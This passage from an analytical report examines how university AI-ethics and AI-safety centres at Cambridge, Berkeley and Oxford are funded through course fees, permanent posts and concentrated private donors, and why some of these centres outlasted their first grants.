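Before the institute opened, CFI already offered a part-time master's course in AI ethics and society and had just started a full-time one in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. By July 2026 the institute also taught a master's course in global risk and both a master's course and a doctorate in human-inspired AI, according to Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*. Each centre therefore has at least one course in its own subject.

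Students pay fees every year, so the income can continue after a research grant ends, but the university takes a share and has to pay for teaching. Cambridge does not appear to publish how much fee income the institute keeps. As an illustration, if 40 students each paid £15,000 and the institute kept half after course costs, it would have £300,000 a year, enough for about three postdoctoral researchers at the £96,000 used for the UKRI hubs. It would need about 133 students on the same terms to replace £1 million a year.

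Courses may matter more for the jobs they justify. A department with students to teach has a reason to employ lecturers for the long term, whereas a research project needs its staff only until it ends. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a staff list from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, includes Charlotte Hammer, an assistant professor in global risk and resilience. Her title matches the name of the master's course, which suggests that teaching helped to create or sustain the post, though the list doesn't give its funding source.

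The AI ethics course attracts people from technology companies, law firms, city councils and the health service. Some employers may pay the fees, so changes in overseas student numbers probably affect recruitment less than they would for a typical British master's course. Recruitment could still fall if the subject became less fashionable or other universities offered cheaper versions.

Teaching also takes time away from research, and the support for it is not always permanent. In May 2026 the institute was recruiting a fixed-term coordinator for its postgraduate courses (University of Cambridge's *Postgraduate Programme Coordinator (Full Time or Part Time, Fixed Term)*). Someone has to answer students' questions and arrange examinations every year a course runs, so the university will have to extend this job or find another way to get the work done.

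### Why these centres outlasted their first grants

Permanent posts explain much of the Berkeley centre's survival. Russell and his colleagues would have stayed in the computer science department whether or not Open Philanthropy renewed the launch grant, and they could have kept the centre's name with very few staff. Price's professorship gave CFI a similar start. But CSER kept going for years with much less secure leadership, so a permanent director is helpful but not essential. Nor does a permanent post guarantee that a centre will survive, since the professor can return to other work.

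The number of funders is a poorer guide to whether a centre will last. CSER had a varied list of funders and no single loss ended it, which is consistent with the idea that several donors keep a centre alive. But CHAI passed its first funding deadline with one dominant funder, and the Oxford institute closed despite having had at least half a dozen over its lifetime. Several small project grants can also expire in the same year. Centres benefit from money that has different end dates and can pay for the same essential people.

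The centres differ most clearly in how well they fit their host departments. CHAI's research falls within computer science, and its professors teach subjects that the department needs anyway. At Cambridge, the fit is mostly administrative. Volcanoes and robotics are unusual subjects for a School of Arts and Humanities, but the School created a home for interdisciplinary work, gave it a manager and found courses for it to teach. By the end, the Future of Humanity Institute fitted its host neither in subject nor in administration.

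This explanation was formed after the outcomes were known, so it risks judging a centre's fit with its host by whether the centre survived. Nobody outside the universities can see how close any of the survivors came to closure. Four centres are also too few to separate the effect of fit from the effects of the directors' personalities or of Cambridge's and Berkeley's finances. A sceptic could reasonably argue that CHAI survived because a rich foundation renewed its grant, and that its ability to survive without such a grant is only now being properly tested.

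### The risk in one large donor

All the money in CHAI's table came from Good Ventures. BERI also employed staff for the centre but did not bring in money from another source, so one decision by Good Ventures could have affected both payrolls. A donor can change its mind for reasons unrelated to a centre's research, such as a fall in the stock market or a new interest.

Such a donor is hard to replace because few others are as large. Tallinn, who helped start CSER, also provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the main private funders of AI safety. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the fund has granted $141 million since 2019, and its 2025 round totalled $34.33 million, with 86 per cent going to AI safety. Replacing the $2.4 million a year that CHAI's renewal provided would take about 8 per cent of the fund's AI safety money for 2025. University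 centres would be competing for that money with independent organisations worldwide.

Funders with different names can also have the same people behind them. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which paid for CSER's director. The institute has had other large donors and makes its own decisions, but it and Tallinn are more likely to lose interest at the same time than a shipping charity and a research council are. These examples show donor concentration at particular centres and funds, but they do not establish Good Ventures' or Tallinn's share of all private spending on AI safety.

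Leverhulme's money carries a different risk, because CFI's grant had an end date known ten years ahead and the Trust likes to start new things. A single donor's change of mind about the dangers of superintelligence was unlikely to end the grant. The Trust committed £120 million across 661 grants in 2024, and its choice of subjects does not depend on one person's view of AI.

Independent organisations face the same problem, and some have reduced it. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit co-founded by Adam Gleave, one of Russell's former doctoral students, raised more than $30 million from several funders at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the ability to "weather funding environment changes" as one benefit. The sum is about two and a half times CHAI's 2021 renewal. A university centre could seek a similar group of donors, though the university would have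 to approve each gift.

More private money may be coming. Longterm Wiki estimates that people at the AI company Anthropic who sympathise with effective altruism could eventually give away $27 billion to $76 billion, based on the company's $380 billion valuation in February 2026. Even the low figure is about 900 times the 2025 AI safety grants of Tallinn's fund, though it would be spread over many years and many causes. There would be more donors, but their wealth would depend on Anthropic's share price. A centre that accepted their gifts might also have to test Anthropic's models, which would give it some of the same conflicts of interest as a laboratory with a corporate sponsor.
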